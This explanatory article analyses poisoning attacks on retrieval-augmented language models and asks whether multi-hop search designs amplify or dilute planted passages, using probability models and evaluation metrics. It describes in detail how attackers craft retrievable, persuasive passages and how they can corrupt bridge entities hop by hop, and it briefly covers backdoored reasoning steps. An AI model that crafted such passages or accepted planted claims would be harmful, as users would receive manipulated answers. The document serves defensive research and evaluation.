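# Does Multi-Step Retrieval Amplify or Dilute Planted Passages?

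## How repeated retrieval works and what a planted passage must achieve

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using texts that a search component has just fetched, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Chatbots that consult Wikipedia, company assistants that consult internal documents and "deep research" products all use some version of it. Anyone who can get a text into the searched collection, by editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website or adding a file to a company's records, can try to influence the answers. A text put there for that purpose is called a planted passage.

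Much of the research on planted passages deals with systems that search once. Many newer systems search several times, using what they have found to write the next query. This could plausibly make them either easier or harder to mislead.

### One search and two conditions

A RAG system consists of a collection of texts (the corpus), a retriever and a language model. The retriever converts the question and every text in the corpus into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that are close together. The retriever scores each text by its similarity to the question and returns the k best, called the top-k passages, where k is often five. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer. In single-pass retrieval, the system retrieves once, using the user's question as the query.

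*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet to succeed against such a system. It must rank among the top k passages for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very high but would not lead the model to that answer. The attack therefore builds each passage P from two pieces, P = S + I, where S gets the passage retrieved and I leads the model to the attacker's answer. To produce I, the attacker asks GPT-4 for about thirty words supporting the false answer, checks that a model reading only those words gives that answer, and tries again if it does not. When the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, S is the target question itself, on the reasoning that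 nothing resembles the question more closely.

In tests on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions answered from Wikipedia, planted passages worked best when they combined a copy of the question with persuasive text. The retriever always returned bare copies of the question, but these succeeded on only 3% of targets. Persuasive text alone succeeded on 69%, because the retriever returned only about half of those passages. The combination succeeded on 97%.

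That last figure is an attack success rate (ASR), here the share of targeted questions for which the system's answer contains the attacker's chosen answer. With PaLM 2, a Google model, as the reader, the rates were 97%, 99% and 91% on three datasets whose corpora hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. This result is usually summarized as "about 90% with five planted texts per question". The retriever also returned five passages per question, so on Natural Questions about 96% of the model's context came from the attacker. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return fifty passages, so that planted text made up roughly a tenth of the context, they reported a success rate of 41%. The success rate therefore depends a good deal on the share of planted text in the context, and that share changes as a multi-step system adds passages with each search.

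### Three designs that search more than once

A single search isn't enough to answer some questions, even when there is no attack. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi et al., 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and searching for the question brings up a Wikipedia article that doesn't mention where it was made. The system has to find out that Mack Rides built it, then look up Mack Rides to learn that the company is German.

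Each link in this chain of facts is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Mack Rides is the bridge entity because it is the answer to one hop and the subject of the next. A sub-query is a query that the system writes for itself along the way. The number of searches can differ from the number of hops, since a system may need three searches to answer one hop.

Self-ask, which Press and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the hops explicit. As Trivedi and colleagues describe it, a prompt has the model break the question into sub-questions, and a call to Google's search service answers each one. For Lost Gravity, the system would ask who manufactured the coaster, get "Mack Rides", then ask where Mack Rides is based and get the final answer, "Germany". Press and colleagues spelled out the steps because they had found a "compositionality gap" in the GPT-3 models. *How Do Language Models Compose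 Functions?* (2025) defines this gap as the proportion of cases where a model gets both hops right separately but the combined question wrong. The same paper also finds the gap in newer models.

IRCoT, proposed by Trivedi and colleagues, searches with the model's own reasoning instead of explicit sub-questions. It first searches on the user's question. The model reads the results and writes one sentence of reasoning, for example that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity, and the system uses that sentence unchanged as the next search query. It keeps the paragraphs from every search, up to a total of 15. The loop ends when the model writes a sentence containing "answer is" or has taken eight steps. A separate reading stage then produces the answer from the question and the collected paragraphs. With no attacker present, IRCoT with GPT-3 found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs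 than a single search did, across four datasets and with the same cap on paragraphs.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is looser, and many later search agents build on it. The model alternates between a thought (free text about what to do next), an action and an observation (what the action returned). In the Wikipedia version, the model can search for an entity, which returns the first five sentences of its page or a list of similar titles; look up a string on the current page; or finish with an answer. In the running example, the model would search for Lost Gravity, read the opening of the article, note in a thought that it needs the maker's home country, and search for Mack Rides. If the opening sentences did not name the maker, it could look up "manufacturer" on the page or try another search.

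The wording of sub-queries varies from run to run, but on this question the designs differ roughly as follows.

| Design | Queries sent | What the model has before it when it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass | The user's question | The question and one set of top-k passages |
| Self-ask | "Who manufactured Lost Gravity?", then "In what country is Mack Rides based?" | The question, the sub-questions and the answer found for each |
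| IRCoT | The user's question, then "Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity." | The question and every paragraph collected, up to 15 |
| ReAct | "Lost Gravity", then "Mack Rides" | All earlier thoughts, actions and observations |

### Where a planted passage gets in, and where it drops out

Suppose an attacker wants the answer "Italy". The *PoisonedRAG* recipe would produce a passage that opens with the user's question and then describes how an Italian factory built the coaster. IRCoT's first query is the user's question, so it retrieves this passage just as a single-pass system would. Self-ask never sends the full question. The passage might still rank well for the sub-question "Who manufactured Lost Gravity?", since most of the words overlap, but it names no manufacturer, so it does little to help the model answer at that hop.

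An attacker who takes the hops into account could instead plant a passage stating that Zamperla, an Italian ride maker, built Lost Gravity. If the model accepts this, the bridge entity is wrong and the next query is about Zamperla. The attacker needs no further planted text, because accurate pages about Zamperla will supply "Italy". A third option is a false passage stating that Mack Rides itself is in Italy. A search for Lost Gravity would probably not retrieve this passage. It matters only if the system resolves the first hop correctly and then searches for Mack Rides.

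The attack can also fail at several points. The system may word its query in a way that leaves the planted passage out of the top k. The model may read the planted passage alongside the genuine article on Lost Gravity and trust the article. Or it may accept Zamperla, search for it, find no trace of Lost Gravity among the company's rides, and backtrack. A planted passage can therefore reach the model at an intermediate step without changing the final answer, and telling these outcomes apart requires separate measures.

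The designs differ in how much they allow that last kind of correction. In ReAct, the model can write a thought that rejects an earlier finding and then search again, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the rejected text stays in its context. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. They attributed 47% to reasoning errors, which include getting stuck repeating the same steps, and another 23% to searches that returned nothing useful and threw the model off course. None of these failures involved an attacker. IRCoT has no step that rejects a paragraph as false. However, its reading stage starts from the paragraphs and ignores the earlier reasoning sentences, so a false sentence about Zamperla would disappear, but the paragraphs retrieved with it would remain. Self-ask does nearly the opposite, keeping the short answer "Zamperla" in view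 with little of the text that might have cast doubt on it.

### Two opposed expectations

One reason to expect more trouble from repeated search is that each hop gives the model another chance to go wrong. In *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the model must pick an entity from retrieved text at every hop, and that each pick shapes the next query and so the evidence it retrieves. An early wrong pick misdirects later searches, yet the finished chain of reasoning looks coherent because the later steps are consistent with the mistake. Their attack rearranges and re-emphasises true statements without planting false ones, but the argument applies however the first mistake arises. If the chance of error at each hop were independent, the total risk would rise with every hop.

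Repeated search may instead give the system more ways to escape a planted passage. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, argue that a system that searches repeatedly can compare a suspicious document with its findings so far, set it aside and keep searching, whereas a single-pass system has to answer from whatever its one search returns. Rewording queries may also help. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found existing attacks less effective against a chat system that rewrites each user message in light of the conversation before searching. They attribute the drop to the rewriting, since the attackers had written their passages for the original wording. A conversation differs somewhat from a multi-hop search, but rewriting should have a similar effect in any system that writes its own queries.

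These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of passages. The escape argument is strongest for a passage written to match the user's question, while the cascade argument is strongest for one that corrupts a bridge entity. Choi and colleagues hold both views. They think iteration protects against simple planted passages but exposes the system to a sequence of passages designed to lead it from one search to the next.

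### What counts as amplification or dilution

Multi-step retrieval amplifies an attack if the same attack succeeds more often than under single-pass retrieval, and dilutes it if it succeeds less often. For example, if a set of planted passages produced the attacker's answer on 60% of questions with one search and on 75% with several, the amplification would be 15 percentage points.

A comparison of single-pass and multi-step retrieval is meaningful only if both use the same model, retriever, corpus, questions and attacker's goal. It must also state the number of planted passages and whether that number is per question or per sub-query. Five per question and five per sub-query are the same number for a system that searches once, but five per sub-query becomes fifteen over three searches. Reporting how many passages the model reads in total also helps, because the single-pass result fell so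 far when genuine text outnumbered planted text.

Published success rates vary widely for reasons unrelated to the number of searches, so comparing high rates from single-pass papers with low rates from papers on search agents is not enough to show what extra searches do. Zhang and colleagues reran the black-box *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions and got 62%, 35 points below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported in the original paper. Both tests were single-pass and used the same retriever, which returned five passages. The planted texts were retrieved equally well in both (a retrieval score of 0.96), so the gap arose after retrieval. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini because PaLM 2 was no longer available, and they suspect that differences in model settings explain the gap. They also chose their own target questions and had a model judge the answers, whereas Zou and colleagues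 looked for the target answer as a string of text.

The figures in *KidnapRAG* are even further from 97%, with the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeding on between 0% and 10% of questions across two agent designs and four models. This gap is weak evidence of dilution because the setups differ. The attacker's goal was to elicit a particular harmful response, which is much harder than swapping one plausible fact for another, and Choi and colleagues planted five documents for each sub-query they observed. They also report no single-pass result for the same models. The attack did considerable damage that its success rate does not measure. With Qwen2.5-32B running ReAct on HotpotQA, it produced the attacker's response 8% of the time but cut correct answers from 68% to 44%.

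A comparison within one paper avoids most of these problems, and *PoisonedRAG* contains one. Zou and colleagues ran their black-box attack against a ReAct agent on the same three datasets, and it succeeded in 72%, 58% and 52% of cases, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for single-pass retrieval with PaLM 2. The goal, the corpora and the five planted texts per question were the same, so the drop of 25 to 41 points looks like dilution. But some of the drop may come from a change of model, because they say they used ReAct's public code and kept their default settings but do not name the model that drove the agent.

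## What a simple probability model predicts

Zhou and colleagues turn the cascade argument into a formula. Suppose an attack makes the system pick the wrong entity at hop i with probability p_i. The system then gets that hop right with probability 1 − p_i. If the hops are independent, the chance of getting all k hops right is the product of these terms, and the chance of at least one wrong pick is whatever remains:

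P(chain corrupted) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

In one example, the attack succeeds 30% of the time at each of three hops. The system avoids the attack at all three hops with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chain fails about 66% of the time, more than twice the rate at any one hop.

The same arithmetic is common in work on ordinary mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model with accuracy p on each step completes t steps with probability p^t if its accuracy is constant, the steps are independent and it never corrects itself. They offer this as an illustration, and their experiments show that accuracy changes from step to step.

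The formula for attacks makes similar assumptions, that the hops are independent and that the system never corrects a wrong pick, and also assumes that the attacker targets every hop. Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption that wrong picks are never corrected by arguing that the searches that follow a wrong pick are unlikely to expose it (the cascade argument).

Even if all this holds, the 66% is not evidence of amplification, because the 30% it is compared with is the rate for one hop of the same chain. Amplification means that the attack succeeds more often than it would against a system that searches once and answers the whole question. The attack might succeed against that system much more than 30% of the time, so a fair comparison needs a calculation that covers both systems.

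### Exposure, adoption and carry-through

For a planted passage to decide the final answer from step i, three things have to happen, and each has its own probability:

- Exposure, e_i: the passage enters the text that the language model reads at that step.
- Adoption, a_i: having read it, the model accepts the false claim.
- Carry-through, c_i: having accepted the claim, the model keeps it through the later steps, and it determines the final answer.

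The chance of success at one step is then p_i = e_i × a_i × c_i. In the Lost Gravity example, exposure means the passage naming Zamperla as the manufacturer ranks high enough to reach the model. Adoption means the model accepts Zamperla as the manufacturer, and carry-through means it answers "Italy" without backtracking. Zhou and colleagues' p_i covers a wrong pick but not what happens afterwards, so their formula in effect sets every c_i to 1.

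All three can be less than 1. Zou and colleagues traced their attack's failures to two causes. The retriever missed some of the planted texts, which is a failure of exposure. The language model that wrote the planted texts had also accidentally included the correct answer in some of them, so the system answered correctly even when it retrieved only planted texts.

Carry-through was low in one study of a different kind of attack. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) tested backdoors, which an attacker plants in a model's training data instead of in a searched collection. With 5.7% to 17.4% of the training data poisoned, a planted reasoning step appeared in the model's written reasoning in 10% to 64% of runs, but the planted logic reached the final answer in only 3% to 19%. In some runs the model ignored the planted step or returned to the original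 problem. These rates do not transfer to retrieval, but a system would look several times more vulnerable if evaluators counted success at the intermediate step instead of in the final answer.

Carry-through also depends on when the false claim arrives. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents misleading documents at different times. On average, 40.5% of the final reports endorsed the false conclusion when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived midway and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A claim that arrives late passes through fewer later steps, so c_i needs a separate value for each step.

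### Three worked cases

The numbers in this section are illustrations, chosen to show how the calculation behaves. They are not data from any experiment.

In one example, a system searches only once. The planted passages open with a copy of the user's question, so the probability of exposure is high, at 0.9. When exposed, the model accepts the planted claim 70% of the time. It then answers immediately, so no later step can discard the claim, and the attack succeeds 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time.

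Now suppose the same passages target a system that searches three times, using sub-queries it writes itself. The passages no longer match the wording of the queries, so exposure falls to 0.4 per step. This large drop is plausible because *Confundo* (2026) found that even slight rephrasing of a question can halve an attack's effectiveness. Adoption falls to 0.5 because a passage written for the whole question often contains little about the sub-question. Carry-through is 0.6, since later searches may retrieve something that contradicts the claim. Each step succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12%, so the chance of at least one success in three independent steps is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. The extra searches dilute the attack, cutting its success rate in half.

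Suppose instead that the attacker writes separate passages for each of the three sub-queries. Exposure goes back up to 0.9. Adoption stays at 0.5, but carry-through rises to 0.8 because each false claim supplies the fact that the next query needs. The attack now succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once in three steps is 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%. This is an amplification of 11 percentage points over the single search, even though each step is less vulnerable than that search was.

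| Illustrative case | e | a | c | Success per step | Total if steps are independent | Range for any dependence between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, passages match the question | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Three searches, passages match the question | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12% | 32% | 12–36% |
| Three searches, passages match each sub-query | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 36% | 74% | 36–100% |

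Three independent searches match a single search's 63% success rate when each succeeds about 28% of the time. With five searches, about 18% each is enough. An attack can therefore lose more than half of its success rate per search and still do better overall, as long as the searches give it independent chances.

### When the steps depend on one another

The steps may not be independent. Suppose they are fully correlated, so that on each question the attack works at all three steps or at none. The extra searches then add nothing, and passages that match the user's question succeed 12% of the time instead of 32%. The last column of the table gives the limits for any kind of dependence when the per-step rates stay fixed. The total is at least the highest per-step rate and at most the sum of the rates.

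In multi-step retrieval, if the planted passages match the user's question, even the upper limit of 36% is far below 63%, so the attack is diluted whatever the correlation. If they match each sub-query, the total could be as low as 36%, so correlation alone could turn amplification into dilution.

Full correlation is an extreme, but some correlation is likely because questions differ in how easy they are to attack. The language model may have learned the answer to one question well in training and not learned the answer to another at all. If each step succeeds 60% of the time for half the questions and 12% for the other half, the average is still 36% a step. Over three steps, however, the attack succeeds on about 94% of the easy questions and 32% of the hard ones, or 63% overall, and the amplification disappears. Putting an average per-step rate into the formula will therefore tend to overestimate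 the total.

Planted text that stays in the context creates another kind of dependence. IRCoT and ReAct both keep what they retrieve, so a passage retrieved at the first step is still there at the second and third. For passages that match the user's question, the total rises from 32% to about 43% if each rereading gives them another chance of adoption at the same rate. If rereading also raises that rate from 0.5 to 0.7, the total reaches 49%. Both figures exceed the table's limit of 36% because retention raises the per-step rates. But if the model keeps its first judgment of a passage, rereading doesn't help the attacker, and the total is only about 24%.

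Some evidence suggests that text left in a model's context makes it more likely to adopt a false claim later. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that all five models it tested became more willing to accept false claims after unrelated-looking text had appeared in their context, even though the text neither stated the claims nor gave evidence for them. Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes by having models look up numbers and keep a running total, then editing the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reason at length before answering were largely immune. This experiment is more relevant to a system that has already adopted a false claim than to one that has only retrieved it.

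A wrong bridge entity also creates dependence, because it changes what the system searches for next. Once the system has adopted Zamperla, it never searches for Mack Rides, so a second planted passage that places Mack Rides in Italy has almost no chance of exposure. The value of e₂ therefore depends on what happened at the first step. The lower exposure doesn't help the user, because the chain is already wrong.

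The formula can account for this without assuming independence. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a question-answering system, expresses the chance of retrieving every needed passage as a product in which each term is conditional on success at all earlier hops. For an attack, we can similarly define p_i as the success rate at step i among runs where the attack failed at every earlier step. The formula is then exact, but the rates are harder to measure because testing each hop in isolation doesn't yield them.

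Studies without attackers give some idea of how badly a wrong entity derails later searches. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, passed spoken questions through speech recognition, which often garbled names, and then through four retrieval systems. Repeatedly reformulating the query and linking entities in a graph each made the damage worse. With the two combined, the loss caused by the most error-prone accent was 36% to 67% larger than under plain retrieval. These systems still generally gave better answers overall, so they could be the better choice despite being more sensitive to a bad entity. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) examined the wrong answers of a strong search agent and found that the share lacking at least one required passage grew from 62% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop questions. That fits the idea that longer chains offer more places for a search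 to go wrong, although it does not separate wrong bridge entities from other causes.

### The attacker's budget

The worked cases assume attacks of different sizes. At five planted passages per query, the 74% case uses fifteen in total and the 63% case uses five, so part of the apparent amplification comes from the larger attack.

One way to make the comparison fair is to hold the total number of planted passages at five. The attacker could then plant two passages for each of two sub-queries and one for the third. If the steps are independent, multi-step retrieval still amplifies the attack as long as the thinner coverage reduces success per step from 36% to no lower than 28%, a drop of about a fifth.

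It is unclear whether real attacks would lose that much. Zou and colleagues' attack depended heavily on the share of the context that was planted, which suggests a steep loss. But *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses attacks with a single planted text per question, and Zhu and colleagues found that extra misleading documents often added little. Across six combinations of open-source agent framework and language model, one misleading document produced the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports, and five produced it in 58.3%. In Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial product, however, the rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

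An attacker who can plant only a few passages might also do better to aim them all at one hop. Zhou and colleagues note that flipping the weakest hop is enough. Suppose attacks on three hops have success rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. Attacking only the third succeeds 60% of the time, and attacking all three succeeds 71% of the time if the attacks are independent. The formula assumes that every hop is under attack, but an attacker who can tell which hop is weakest would need two more sets of passages to gain an extra 11 percentage points.

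*Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) observes that when a system searches several times for one question, a manipulated document planted once has several chances to enter the context. This is why passages that match the user's question reach 32% in the worked case rather than 12%. To match the sub-queries instead, an attacker needs more passages and also has to predict or observe how the system will word them.

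### Any wrong answer or one chosen answer

So far "success" has been a little vague, because it depends on what the attacker wants. Zhou and colleagues call an attack targeted if it aims for a particular false answer, such as a claim that favours the attacker's product, and untargeted if it aims only to make the system wrong. Their formula for a corrupted chain fits the untargeted goal more naturally because it counts any departure from the correct chain.

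An early error serves the untargeted goal more easily because the attacker doesn't need to control what follows. If the system accepts almost any false manufacturer for Lost Gravity, its next search will be about the wrong company. It will then probably name the wrong country, though it could still be right if that company is also German. To get "Italy", the attacker needs a company that the later search will place in Italy. Zamperla works because genuine pages already list it as an Italian company. To target a country with no well-known ride maker, the attacker would have to invent a company and plant more text about where it is based, which uses up more of the budget.

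The two goals are nearly the same at the last hop, because a passage read there can state the attacker's answer directly. In a hypothetical variation on the worked case, passages that match each sub-query still succeed 36% of the time at each step, but a claim adopted at the first or second step leads to the chosen answer only half the time and to some other wrong answer the rest of the time. A claim adopted at the third step always leads to the chosen answer. The chance of any wrong answer remains about 74%, but the chance of the chosen one is only 44%, because the attacker can't redirect a run that has already gone wrong in some other way.

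If the single-pass rate is 63% for both goals, multi-step retrieval has amplified the damage and diluted the attacker's control over the answer in the same experiment. The *PoisonedRAG* passages in Choi and colleagues' tests partly fit this pattern, since they prevented correct answers much more often than they produced the attacker's response. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, too, it was harder to steer the system to a chosen entity than away from the right one.

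### What experiments have to measure

The calculation can produce dilution or amplification from quite ordinary-looking inputs, so the answer depends on measuring those inputs in real systems. Besides a matched single-pass baseline and a count of planted passages, an experiment that could settle the matter for a given attack would report:

- exposure at each step, adoption among the runs with exposure, and carry-through among the runs with adoption;
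- outcomes for whole runs, question by question, so that correlation between steps shows up instead of disappearing into averages;
- how the attacker divided the planted passages among the sub-queries, and how many searches the system made;
- both the rate of the attacker's chosen answer and the accuracy loss.

An evaluation also has to make clear which runs it counts. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, calculate their main success rate only over runs in which the agent saw planted material. Such a rate leaves out the chance of exposure, which is where the worked cases differ most. The chance of exposure is 0.4 per step when the planted passages match the user's question and 0.9 when they match each sub-query.

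## How attack success is measured and attributed step by step

Suppose two search agents each have a final-answer ASR of 20%, meaning they give the attacker's answer on 20% of attacked questions. Agent A seldom retrieves the planted passages but accepts nearly every one it reads. Agent B retrieves them on almost every question and often accepts them, but its later searches usually turn up evidence that corrects the mistake. Passages written to rank higher would harm agent A far more than agent B, while limiting the number of searches would harm agent B more. These differences can't be seen from final-answer ASR alone.

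Measures taken during the run can distinguish the two agents. These measures differ in which event counts as a success and which runs are included in the denominator, and either choice can change the reported rate by tens of percentage points.

### From exposure to the final answer

Bi and colleagues built a benchmark, HAE-GEO, that follows a false claim through the whole run. Agents answer shopping questions using a collection of web pages, some of which promote invented brands. A search returns only titles, addresses and dates, so the agent has to open a page to read it. Fixed rules then check the log of each run for five states:

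- Exposure (E): a search result or an opened page from the attacker shows the invented brand.
- Adoption (A): before the final answer, the agent writes something that treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim in its favour.
- Verification (V): the agent searches for independent evidence about the brand, then opens a page that is new to it and does not come from the attacker.
- Recovery (R): having adopted the brand, the agent verifies it in this sense and does not endorse it in the final answer.
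- Endorsement (Y): the final answer presents the brand positively, even if only as "worth considering".

The main measure is the fooled rate:

fooled rate = (runs with E and Y) / (runs with E)

In the terms of the probability model, this merges adoption and carry-through into one number for the whole run. The verification-to-recovery rate isolates a later stage:

verification-to-recovery rate = (runs with R) / (runs with E, A and a verification after A)

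These definitions affect how the rates compare with those in other papers. An agent counts as exposed even if it sees the brand name only in a page title, so some exposed agents never opened the page. An agent that adopts a brand and later leaves it out counts as recovered only if it checked the brand, and an agent that adopted several brands must verify all of them.

Each added condition also leaves fewer runs in the denominator. When the prompt urged caution, only 11, 9 and 3 runs, pooled across ten models, qualified for the verification-to-recovery rate at the three levels of attack. At the last level, a different outcome in one run would move the rate by 33 percentage points.

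### Wrong searches and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues measure success earlier, when the model picks an entity. They call this pick a binding and infer it from the agent's next search. Once a document edited by the attacker is in the context, the first search for an entity outside the correct chain counts as an untargeted success. A targeted success requires a search for the decoy the attacker chose.

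Wrong final answers are counted separately from searches for a wrong entity, and the two counts can differ widely. GPT-5.1 running ReAct searched for a wrong entity on 120 of 144 questions but gave a wrong final answer on 91. So at most 76% of the questions with a wrong search also ended in a wrong answer.

An agent may search for a wrong entity without having accepted it. For example, an agent that reads that Zamperla built Lost Gravity might search for Zamperla to check the claim. Binding-level ASR counts that search as a successful attack, whereas HAE-GEO could count a similar search as the start of verification. However, binding-level ASR has the advantage of needing only the agent's queries, which an evaluator can often see even when the provider hides the model's reasoning.

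### Scoring the drift of the reasoning

Counting events misses gradual changes, so Choi and colleagues also score the text of the reasoning. For two of these scores, they convert each reasoning step into a vector and compare vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and lower otherwise.

Path divergence compares the attacked run with an unattacked run on the same question. Because the runs may differ in length, a procedure called dynamic time warping (DTW) matches their steps in order, pairing one step with several where necessary. It returns the average distance between matched steps, where distance is 1 minus the cosine and so lies between 0 and 2. If Z stands for the steps of a run, ΔZ for the moves from each step to the next, and the labels "clean" and "att" for the two runs, the score is:

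D = α × DTW(Z_clean, Z_att)/2 + (1 − α) × DTW(ΔZ_clean, ΔZ_att)/2

The weight α balances differences in content against differences in the direction of the reasoning. A high score shows only that the reasoning changed. An agent that flags a passage as suspicious and runs three extra searches to check it would also diverge from its unattacked run.

Target redirection measures whether the reasoning moved towards the attacker's answer. It takes the gain in similarity to that answer between the first and last steps, and subtracts the gain in similarity to the correct answer:

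T = [cos(last, target) − cos(first, target)] − [cos(last, correct) − cos(first, correct)]

If similarity to "Italy" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while similarity to "Germany" rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Across 1,200 attacked questions, Choi and colleagues found an average score of 0.31 for successful attacks and about zero for failed ones. Path divergence was less closely related to success. Part of the link between redirection and success probably comes from how redirection is measured, because the last reasoning step of a successful attack often contains the attacker's answer.

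The third score, answer preference, probes the model after each step. It measures how readily the model would produce a given action next, such as finishing with "Germany":

preference = (mean probability of the action's tokens) × exp(−mean entropy)

Tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token. A mean probability of 0.8 and a mean entropy of 0.5 give 0.8 × 0.61, or about 0.49.

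Choi and colleagues compare the correct answer with the action the attacker wants at each stage. Until the last stage, that action is a particular search. A high target score halfway through a run therefore means that the model is likely to run the attacker's chosen search, though it may not yet favour the attacker's answer. The score also requires token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model the evaluator runs but often unavailable for a commercial product.

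### One set of runs, eight rates

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent faces 100 attacked questions, 80 of which it answers correctly without the attack. Planted passages reach the model on 60 questions. On 40 of those, the model adopts the false claim and searches for the wrong entity.

Of these 40 runs, 24 end with the attacker's answer and 16 drop the claim. The agent checks the claim against an independent page in 10 of the 40, and drops it in 6 of those 10. Of the 80 questions the agent answers correctly without the attack, it searches for the wrong entity on 32 and gives a wrong answer on 28. It gets the other 20 wrong with or without the attack.

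| Event counted | Runs in the denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | All 100 attacked questions | 24% |
| Attacker's answer | 60 with exposure | 40% |
| Attacker's answer | 40 with adoption | 60% |
| Search for a wrong entity | 80 normally solved | 40% |
| Any wrong answer | 80 normally solved | 35% |
| Any wrong answer | All 100 attacked questions | 48% |
| Claim dropped | 40 with adoption | 40% |
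| Claim dropped after a check | 10 with adoption and a later check | 60% |

A paper could report that this attack succeeds 24% of the time or 60% of the time, and both figures would be correct.

The choice of denominator can also affect whether an attack looks diluted. Suppose a single-pass system is exposed on 90 of the same 100 questions and gives the attacker's answer on 36. Multi-step retrieval then lowers the success rate over all attacked questions from 36% to 24%. The rate over exposed runs is 40% for both systems, because the whole reduction comes from retrieving the planted passages less often. Someone choosing between the systems needs the rate over all attacked questions, while the rate over exposed runs helps explain why the systems differ.

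Exposed runs, in which the agent encounters a planted passage, are not a random sample of all runs. An agent that searches longer on hard questions will encounter planted passages more often on those questions, and it may also be easier to mislead on them. Changing the number of searches can therefore change the mix of questions used to calculate the attack success rate among exposed runs.

### Questions that the system already gets wrong

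In the invented example, 20 of the 48 wrong answers are unrelated to the attack. To exclude such errors, Zhou and colleagues count only questions that an agent answers correctly when unattacked. They also require the agent to follow the intended route, which excludes runs where the model skips a hop or recalls the answer from training. The filter matters less when the attacker wants one particular false answer, since a system seldom gives that answer by accident.

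Choi and colleagues apply no such filter. They draw 100 questions at random from each dataset and report accuracy with and without an attack. This works for comparing attacks on one system, but the accuracy loss cannot exceed the unattacked accuracy. One of their agents, WebThinker running a DeepSeek model, answered only 17% of questions correctly on the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue without an attack, so no attack could have lowered its accuracy by more than 17 points.

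Filtering can also skew comparisons between single-pass and multi-step retrieval. A single-pass system solves fewer multi-hop questions, and those it solves will tend to need only one search. If each system has its own filtered set, the two success rates will be based on different questions. A fairer filtered comparison uses only the questions both systems solve and reports the results for all questions alongside.

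Filtering questions with one clean run is also noisy. A question that the agent solves half the time can pass the filter by luck, and the agent will then fail it half the time even without an attack. A second clean run on the filtered questions shows how many failures to expect without planted text.

### Finding the step and the passage responsible

None of these rates identifies which planted passage caused a wrong answer. The step with the most obvious error is often not where the problem began, because later steps build on earlier mistakes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that scores each step for signs of error, then uses the model's attention patterns to trace errors back to the earlier steps they depended on.

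Tracing the final answer to its source can mislead in the same way. In the Zamperla attack, a search for the text behind "Italy" may lead to an accurate page about the company. To find the planted passage, the investigator has to trace "Zamperla" instead, which requires a record of the intermediate steps.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces influence within a single search. Its tool, TRACE, calculates how strongly each token in the retrieved passages affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It looks for influential words that recur across passages, then repeats the calculation with those words as the target. Against the *PoisonedRAG* attack, with five planted passages per question, the flagged words included part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two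 datasets and over 70% on HotpotQA.

An attack that plants a single passage for each hop might not produce such repetition. Genuine passages can also agree with one another. When Chen and colleagues tested 17 sets of genuine passages chosen because several supported the same answer, TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of tests, compared with 13% for ordinary sets.

Another option is to have a language model read the log and name the faulty step. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best accuracy of this approach is about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs, and proposes an experiment instead. The evaluator keeps the run unchanged up to a chosen step, changes one thing, such as what a tool returned, then lets the agent continue from there several times and compares the outcomes.

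To measure a planted passage's effect, the evaluator replaces it with a genuine passage from the same corpus. Simply deleting it would also shorten the context and increase the share taken up by any other planted text. The evaluator must also decide whether later searches can retrieve the passage again. Replacing it in one set of results measures the effect of that exposure, while removing it from the corpus measures its effect over the whole run.

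### Dividing the credit between hops

Suppose an attacker plants one passage for each hop of a set of two-hop questions. The evaluators run every combination, with these invented results:

| Planted passages present | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Hop 1 only | 30% |
| Hop 2 only | 20% |
| Both | 40% |

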